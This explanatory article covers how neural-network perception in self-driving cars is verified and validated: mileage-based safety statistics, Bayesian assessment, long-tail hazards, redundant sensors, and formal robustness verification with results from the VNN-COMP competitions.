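# Verifying and Validating Neural-Network Perception in Self-Driving Cars

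## How a self-driving car sees and plans, and what testing it means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS), its onboard hardware and software, does all of the driving while it is on, with no person supervising. The best-known operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) report *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total at more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Rivals with a different design have begun to follow. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reports that the British company Wayve launched a robotaxi in London in 2026, and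 that Tesla put a few driverless cars on the road in Austin, Texas, at a launch closed to the press and public.

An ADS has two main tasks, perception and planning. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the surroundings, and planning uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. Neural networks do most of the perception and a growing share of the planning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They give the network recorded examples, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to the right answer.

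### From sensor signals to the brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour along a street lined with parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. At first, the camera image shows only a strip of coat at the edge of the van, and the lidar picks up a few laser returns from a shoulder.

Those laser returns come from lidar, which measures the distance and shape of objects by timing reflected light pulses. Cameras supply the colour and detail the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo uses all three, along with a detailed map made in advance. Tesla relies on cameras alone, a choice Waymo disputes, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

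To detect objects, the software next matches the lidar points to the camera pixels that lie in the same direction, and a network converts the combined signal into a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a size and a confidence score. The network learned to do this from recordings in which people, or larger networks, had marked every pedestrian, car and cyclist. The strip of coat enters the list only if its score passes a threshold. If engineers set the threshold too low, the car brakes for shadows, but if they set it too high, the car misses the half-hidden pedestrian for another few frames.

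A single detection has a position but no reliable speed, so a tracker links detections from one frame to the next. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian crossing the road who moves 15 centimetres between frames is walking at 1.5 metres per second. But an error of 5 centimetres in each position puts that estimate out by about 0.7 metres per second, so the tracker has to average over several frames. Radar is of limited help here because it measures only speed towards or away from the car. Many trackers use hand-written formulas, but newer systems learn this step too.

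Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. A network trained on past traffic estimates the probability that the pedestrian will walk on into the lane, stop, or step back. Training data for this step are easy to get because the recording itself shows what happened next. The planner then scores possible paths for the car on collision risk, legality and comfort, and in this case selects hard braking. Engineers used to write the scoring rules themselves, but increasingly a network learns to plan by imitating human drivers or by trial and error in simulation.

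If half a second passes between the pedestrian's first appearance and the start of braking, the car travels 6.7 metres before it begins to slow. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 12.8 metres to stop, for a total of 19.5 metres. If the detector takes a fifth of a second longer to detect the strip of coat, the car is still moving at about 6 metres per second, or 14 miles per hour, at the point where it would otherwise have stopped. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, used a similar case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain the company's design in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

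### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain from detection to planning is modular, meaning that separate parts pass each other outputs that a person can read. This makes testing much easier, because engineers who know which objects were present in a recorded scene can compare them with the perception output without considering what the car did next. But the list of objects leaves out information. An entry such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, 1.5 metres per second" doesn't show that the person is looking at a phone. Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables that are enough for good driving.

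An end-to-end system uses one neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, to turn sensor data into a driving path. Training compares the proposed path with the one a good driver took and passes the error back through every layer, including those that handle raw pixels. No stage has to output the label "pedestrian", because the network learns to slow the car from recordings in which drivers slowed in similar situations. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended this approach in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He gave examples of judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to steer round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.

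Tesla and Wayve publish little about the inside of their systems, so a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA makes a better illustration. The network in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. Its output is a path of 64 points,

τ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ)}, i = 1, …, 64,

where x and y give the car's position, θ its heading, and successive points lie a tenth of a second apart. The path thus covers the next 6.4 seconds. A successor that NVIDIA presented in August 2026, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights, accepts up to seven cameras and produces a written reason along with the path. A written reason looks like a replacement for the lost list of objects. It is a weaker one than it looks, since the developers of *Alpamayo-R1* needed a special stage of training to make the stated reasons and the chosen paths agree.

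In practice the two designs have been converging. The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has one network that fuses the sensor signals into objects, a second that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a third that predicts the movements of other road users and proposes a path. The system is end-to-end in the sense that error signals travel back through all three networks during training, but it still outputs objects that engineers can inspect. A separate layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's design for production cars also combines approaches, with a classical system and a reasoning network each proposing a path and another layer picking one.

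Waymo maintains that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar. Axios pointed out that such a bar also favours the company with the longest head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. For a tester, whether a system is called end-to-end matters less than whether it has any intermediate output to check. Even a separate checking layer can do much less about a pedestrian missing from its own inputs than about a path that runs too close to a detected one, which it can reject.

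### Levels, operating conditions and remote help

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for how much of the driving a car must handle alone. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes any restriction on where and when the system can drive. Carmakers sell Level 2 systems widely. IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare, places Waymo at Level 4 and says that Level 5 does not yet exist.

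The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. "Level 4" therefore specifies who has to brake for the pedestrian behind the van, but not how reliably the braking happens.

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. An operator can also narrow the conditions of a running service, as Waymo did when it temporarily restricted freeway driving in November 2026 (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). The ODD determines what the test evidence has to cover. For example, a thousand faultless hours on dry motorways provide little evidence that a car can handle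 a street lined with parked vans.

A driverless car can also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice but does not steer it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. Such help comes too slowly to be of use when a pedestrian is 20 metres away, and it comes only if the system detects that it has a problem. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, said the dangerous case is a car that is confused but keeps driving without requesting help.

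### How engineers check ordinary car software

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system is safe and fit for its real use, including where the specification is incomplete. A car that stops for every pedestrian in its lane, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if it ignores a child about to run into the lane.

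Engineers rely heavily on verification for most car software. For example, an electric window must reverse before it presses on a hand with more than 100 newtons. Engineers write down that requirement and break it into smaller ones: the sensor must report the motor current every few milliseconds, one function must convert current into force, and another must compare the force with the limit and reverse the motor. They test each piece separately. A tester tries forces just below, at and just above the limit, and a colleague reads the code line by line. Because the code treats every force between, say, 20 and 90 newtons alike, one test in that range can represent the rest. A coverage tool confirms that the tests have run every branch of the program.

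ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures of electronic systems, makes this routine stricter for more dangerous hazards. Engineers grade the danger of each hazard by how often people face it, how well a driver could control it and how badly it could injure someone. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on applying such methods to neural networks and held workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that the standard's demands largely conflict with the nature of these networks.

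### Why the routine breaks down for a learned function

The first difficulty is specifying the requirement, because "detect every pedestrian" doesn't define a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair surely counts, as does a child on an adult's shoulders or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a car, but a life-size figure on an advertisement does not. Nobody can list every case, and each one would still have to be described in terms of pixels. The number of possible colour images of one million pixels has more than seven million digits.

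*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the ODD as a whole. Engineers can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs and road users, but they cannot specify every texture, colour and angle of light, so the description stays coarse. The world also changes after the description is written. Electric scooters appeared after many training sets were collected, and a network trained on those sets will generally label a rider as a pedestrian. A predictor that expects walking pace will then misjudge where the rider will be in two seconds.

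Without a full specification, developers rely on labelled examples, and what the network learns from them is spread across its weights. Borg and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of millions for an advanced network of the time. No single weight represents "pedestrian", so a reviewer cannot inspect that concept the way they can read the line of code that compares a force with 100 newtons. Code coverage tools do not help either, because a typical network runs the same multiplications for every image. One picture can exercise all of the code without showing how the network will handle the next one. Repairs are also awkward, because retraining a network to recognise scooter riders changes weights that it also uses to recognise everyone else.

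One test of a network also can't stand in for similar tests, the way it could with the window, because small changes in the input, some of them trivial to a human eye, can alter the network's output. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that a network misses because of an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead it. In their account, a condition in the scene triggers a weakness in the network, which produces a wrong output, which may lead to dangerous behaviour. But if the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops, so a count of perception errors does not by itself measure danger on the road.

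Another problem is the long tail, the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. But a developer who records 10 million miles of driving has about a one-in-ten chance of capturing any particular kind, so roughly 90,000 kinds never appear in the data.

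Ordinary training makes the imbalance worse, because it minimises the average error over all n examples,

(1/n) × (error₁ + error₂ + … + errorₙ),

in which each example has the same weight. Safety engineers reckon risk as exposure multiplied by severity, and on that measure a rare miss that kills someone can outweigh thousands of harmless ones. Developers can correct for this by giving dangerous cases more weight or by adding more of them to the training set. Abrecht and colleagues discuss both remedies, but either one requires a developer to have thought of the case, or found it, beforehand.

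Judging the safety of such a system requires several kinds of evidence. Statistical theory can be used to calculate how many miles would demonstrate a given level of safety, and mathematical proof can settle whether a network has certain narrow properties. Developers test perception on recorded data, run the whole system in simulation, and then test it on tracks and public roads with a safety driver on board. They assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In some places, a regulator must approve the cars before they may operate. Once a fleet is on the road, its crash rate and investigations of its failures help check the earlier evidence. Comparing past forecasts with what happened helps check how well the industry judges its own progress.

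## How many miles of driving would show that a car is safe

The most direct way to judge a driverless car's safety is to let it drive and compare its deaths per mile with the rate for human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Because deaths are this rare, a car could travel tens of millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the average driver.

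### From a crash rate to a mileage

Let r be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of getting through a mile without one is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly exp(−rn). Now suppose the car is no better than a human driver, so that r is the human rate. The tester wants to drive far enough that such a car would very probably have had a fatal crash by then. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, the distance follows from

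exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safer than a person. Cars that are safer than people would also often fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of that rate would fail about a quarter of the time. The tester can continue after one death, but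 then needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

Aerospace engineers had met this problem long before. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the RAND work mentions neither of its two aerospace predecessors, both almost 25 years older. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours, which by the 3/r rule would take three billion hours of failure-free flight to demonstrate. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators ask for proof that the developer followed good practice, rather than such a demonstration, for software and other design faults. That option is weaker for a neural network because it has no full specification.

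Driving without a fatal crash only sets an upper limit on a fleet's death rate. Estimating the rate requires deaths to count. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. A safer fleet would have to drive farther for the same precision, and one with half the human death rate would need twice the distance.

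Showing that a car beats human drivers is harder still when the difference is small. If h is the human rate and a the car's true rate, the required distance is

n = a × ((1.645 + z)/(h − a))²,

where 1.645 limits the chance of passing a car that is no better than people to 5%, and z sets the chance that a better car passes. For a car that is truly 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock first set z to zero and obtained 5 billion miles. But at that distance the safer car passes only half the time. Raising its chance to 80% (z = 0.842) brings the figure to 11 billion miles. For a car that is 5% safer it is 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates enters as a square.

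Even these figures are somewhat low, because they treat the human death rate as an exact constant, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The fleet of 100 cars, however, now looks small. A thousand cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in 15 months, and Waymo alone has passed 200 million. But developers still cannot cover the distance before exposing the public to the cars, which was Kalra and Paddock's main point. They concluded that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing.

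### Injuries as a stand-in for deaths

The precision of these estimates depends on how many events the tester has counted, and more miles help only by adding events. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a tester who counts injuries instead of deaths needs roughly one seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock give the following figures for 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
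|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

But the ratio of 70 injuries per death comes from human drivers, who tailgate, drink and look at their phones, and a computer may have a different ratio. A self-driving car might rarely hit anything in slow traffic but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian when driving fast, and not brake at all. If it caused 30 injuries and 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, then after 20 million miles it would have caused about 6 injuries, where human drivers would have caused 15. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The car would also be nearly 40% more deadly than a human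 driver, but 20 million miles would be too few to show this, because the expected number of deaths over that distance is only 0.3.

Total risk can also fall while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, warn of this risk transfer, which would happen if passengers became much safer and cyclists somewhat less safe. Crashes are also hard to count, because people don't report many minor ones to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the rates for human drivers to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A tester who uses crashes can therefore halve or double the apparent advantage of a driverless car by choosing either the reported or the adjusted rate as the benchmark, but there is far less room to do this with deaths.

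### Same risk, same roads

The formula exp(−rn) assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give reasons to doubt this for a fleet. All the cars run the same software, with the same defects, so a single event can trigger a defect in many of them at once. Their examples include a blizzard, a change of the clocks and Halloween costumes. A large fleet could drive 275 million miles between November and September without testing how the cars handle Halloween.

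The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive later. Suppose a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles in good conditions and 5 on wet nights. If wet nights make up 2% of its testing, its average rate is 0.59, well below the human figure. If they make up 20% of its commercial service, the average rises to 1.4, even though the car is the same. Bishop and colleagues consider the constant-risk model a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but only if past driving is a fair sample of future driving. A small test fleet can hardly provide such a sample for a whole country.

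*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating how much a safety guarantee weakens when a system moves to a new environment. The method builds a model of the system's perception errors in one environment, then uses data from the new one to estimate the probability that the model still holds there. The lower that probability, the weaker the safety claim. So far the researchers have applied the method to a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that must rock itself up a hill, both very different from driving on city streets.

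### What an update does to the evidence

Self-driving companies change their software all the time, but the standard statistical methods don't allow for this. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that the failure rate must be the same in the period when the data were collected and the period the claim covers. Under the usual methods, any change to the car resets the mileage count to zero. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) puts software updates, perhaps weekly ones, at the top of his list of threats to mileage calculations.

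Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a software update every Monday. A week without a death supports the claim that the death rate is at most 3/4,000,000 per mile, or 75 per 100 million miles, which is almost 70 times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles on one version, the company would have to go well over a year without changing the software, even to fix faults it found.

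Discarding all earlier miles seems excessive if an update only rewords a message on the passenger screen. It seems more reasonable after retraining, because the network's abilities share the same weights and a change meant to improve one can affect the others. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove defects from a machine-learning system may only make its failure rate rise and fall, without a clear downward trend. A separate safety monitor doesn't remove the difficulty. Its effectiveness depends on which mistakes the driving software makes, so a monitor that caught most of the old network's errors may miss those of the new one.

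### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Assessors know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor states how probable various crash rates seem before the test (the prior), and each crash-free mile then makes the lower rates more probable. However, the prior must be a full probability curve, which no one can really justify, and when the data contain no deaths, the shape of that curve largely determines the answer.

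Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a probability θ that the car has met an engineering goal ε, for example a death rate a hundred times below the human rate p. Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one yields the least confidence after the test. With no deaths, this worst case puts all of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining probability just above p, the rate the tester wants to rule out. The result is short when written as odds:

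odds after n clean miles = θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n).

An assessor who starts 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost the same as in the RAND calculation.

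So the method can cut the required mileage to a quarter, but the saving comes entirely from assuming 90% confidence, before the driving starts, that the car meets the goal of about one death per 9 billion miles. Someone has to justify that 90% using simulation, design reviews and experience with similar systems. One of the method's developers conceded in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". The method also can't support a claim that the death rate is lower than the goal, however far the car drives without a death.

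If one death occurs, the formula of Zhao and colleagues raises the requirement for the human-level claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, even for the assessor who began 90% sure. The requirement rises because the worst case now includes the possibility that a car which met its goal would be almost perfect, and such a car would be unlikely to have killed anyone so soon.

The level of detail in the records also matters, because a vaguer log can support more confidence than a detailed log of the same events. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long run without failures. If the log records only that a failure occurred, confidence recovers after enough further correct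 decisions. If the log also records which type it was, and the assessor cannot put a minimum on how often each type occurs, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there.

Zhao and colleagues carry evidence across an update by adding one more number, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is certain about the update, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million. At 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong prior belief was about the old version and applies to the new one only through the uncertain assumption that it is no worse.

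At 80%, further clean driving by the old version eventually counts against the new one. A cautious assessor has to allow that the doubt about the update applies in the case where the old version was extremely safe, and a longer clean record makes that case more likely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this effect for updates that are probably improvements however good the old version was, such as adding an independent monitor. Retraining will seldom qualify, since it can remove some errors and add others. Even for updates that qualify, unlimited driving by the old version cannot raise the guaranteed confidence on release day above the confidence in the update itself.

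A more modest claim needs less evidence. Bishop and colleagues ask only whether the fleet will get through its next stretch of driving without a mishap. An assessor who is 92% sure beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault can, after any mishap-free period, be 95% sure that the fleet will drive five times as far without a mishap. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, that driving takes only about 1.45 times as long as the mishap-free period did. This approach suits a gradual rollout and works best for simple vehicles in places like mines. For cars on public roads, it covers the early phase at most, because hardly anyone could be 92% sure that such complex software has no dangerous fault, and a single mishap invalidates the argument.

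### Why fixing every observed failure may not be enough

Developers repair the failures they find, but whether enough driving and repairing will make a car safe depends on how the hazards are distributed. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, showed why with two hypothetical cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. It meets every kind about ten times, and the engineers may fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. It meets about 1% of them. After the engineers fix every failure they saw, the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

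The general rule uses the same exponential as before. If hazard i occurs at rate rᵢ, the chance that it has not appeared in T miles is exp(−rᵢT), so the rate that remains after perfect repairs is

r₁exp(−r₁T) + r₂exp(−r₂T) + …

Common hazards drop out of this sum quickly, while the long tail, which Koopman calls a heavy tail, stays in it almost untouched.

Whether real traffic looks like the second car is an empirical matter, and Koopman's own slide on the subject carries a question mark. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* describes rare weather, unusual traffic and sudden emergencies as a long tail. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests a mechanism: if failures arise when any six of 100 subsystems interact, there are a trillion places for them to occur. (That counts every ordering separately. Without the repeats there are about 1.2 billion, still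 far too many to repair one by one.)

A developer can check its own logs for signs of a heavy tail. In Koopman's example, both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all of the first car's are repeats and nearly all of the second car's are new. The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, estimates the rate of surprises that will remain after the repairs. For this check, engineers have to agree on what counts as the same kind of surprise, which is not obvious for a network whose errors depend on backgrounds and lighting.

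The argument's weakest assumption is that each repair removes exactly one hazard. A network trained on a few strange costumes may well cope with others, so one repair could remove many related hazards. A repair can also fail. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining sometimes doesn't correct even the observed problem, possibly because it is hard to find the data that would change an end-to-end system's unwanted behavior. His standard is that developers must catch enough rare cases that people will accept the risk from the rest.

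### Do two sensor systems multiply their reliability?

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has promoted a way to reduce the test mileage needed. A car carries two perception systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and each can detect obstacles without the other. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two systems that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. By the 3/r rule, a developer can demonstrate the one-in-10,000 rate with 30,000 faultless encounters for each system, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take 300 million.

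The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, and even a small departure from independence makes the product far too low. Suppose 1% of each system's misses have a cause that makes both fail, such as thick spray from a lorry or a mistake in the labels used to train both networks. The chance of a double miss is then about 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, which is a hundred times the product. For the chance to stay within a factor of two of the product, shared causes would have to account for no more than about one miss in 10,000.

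Nor does it take a single cause that disables both systems. Suppose that 1% of encounters are difficult, say a pedestrian in dark clothes half hidden on a wet night, and that in these each system misses one pedestrian in 100, independently of the other. Elsewhere neither ever fails. Each system still misses one in 10,000 overall, but the chance of a double miss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, again one in a million. In general, if q is the chance of a miss in a given situation and is the same for both systems,

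chance of a double miss = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The simple product leaves out the variance, and the variance is large whenever the same situations are hard for both systems.

Two systems are still better than one. In both examples the pair misses a hundred times fewer pedestrians than either system alone, and lidar works when it is too dark for a camera. But a car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle will have roughly as many false alarms as the two systems combined. Redundant perception also doesn't help if the planner mishandles a pedestrian that both systems have detected.

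The separate tests are unlikely to detect this dependence. If both systems miss the same encounter once in a million times, there is only a 3% chance of seeing a double miss in 30,000 encounters. A developer can look for shared weaknesses by concentrating tests on wet nights and other hard conditions, but only in the conditions it thought to include. Without some other argument for independence, the developer needs about 300 million encounters with both systems running to confirm the one-in-100-million figure, and multiplying the separate rates was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

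## What can be proved mathematically about a driving network

A mathematical proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried, while test driving only samples a network's behavior, no matter how many miles the car covers. It is hard to find a set that matters for safety and that a computer can still analyze.

### Local robustness

Most researchers choose the set of images very close to one given image. Let x be a camera image that a network f labels "pedestrian". The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

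f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

When brightness is measured from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 1/255, which lets each brightness value change by up to one step, the smallest change a digital image normally records. A person cannot see the difference. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and the number of images within one step of it can have 1,466 digits. Nobody can test them all, so verification tools calculate limits on the network's output instead.

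A network with two pixels and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Each neuron here adds or subtracts its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.45.

A positive score means "pedestrian". For the image x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.35. We want to know whether the score stays positive when each pixel may change by up to 0.1.

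Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first pixel, x₁, lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second, x₂, between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. Because this bound is below zero, it does not prove that the score stays above zero. It does not establish an error either, because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, and these cannot occur together.

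Branch and bound removes such contradictions by splitting the problem. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is at most 0.3 and the score is at least 0.05. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.7, h₁ is at least 0.9 and the score is again at least 0.05. The two halves cover every case, so the network is robust at this image.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Linear bound propagation carries formulas through the network as well as ranges. In this example, neither neuron's sum can be negative, so the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.45, which is never below 0.15. When a neuron's sum could be positive or negative, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines, which makes the bound looser. If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits on that neuron and checks the off and on cases separately. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample, an allowed image that changes the label.

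With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most branches early, but no known method does so quickly for every network. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, note that exact verification is NP-hard. A fast method for all networks would therefore also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody has found one.

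One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, a neuron that computes max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks built from such neurons, with extra neurons that rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with m + 2n neurons, and deciding whether its output can reach a certain value amounts to solving the formula. Four tools solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables, so NP-hardness does not prevent success on particular networks.

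### From Reluplex to current tools

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made exact verification workable for a network with a practical purpose. It extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and split a neuron into separate cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Reluplex's running times ranged from seconds to days, and some problems never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

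VNN-COMP has compared neural-network verification tools every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

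A solved problem can be a proof or a disproof, and more than a third of α,β-CROWN's solutions were counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the problems also concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 weights. The results for individual sets are therefore more informative than the total:

| Task (results of α,β-CROWN) | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
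| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The traffic-sign row matters most for driving. Its solve rate is 80%, but the network failed in every solved case, and no tool proved robustness for any sign. The tools did better on a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 cases on that network, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still mark the object correctly.

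How hard a network is to verify does not depend on its size alone. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, yet 77 of their problems remained undecided because their internal operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. Most large AI models are transformers.

The tools can give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, far more than any other tool, but the set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. The organisers aim in the long term to require proofs that a separate program can check.

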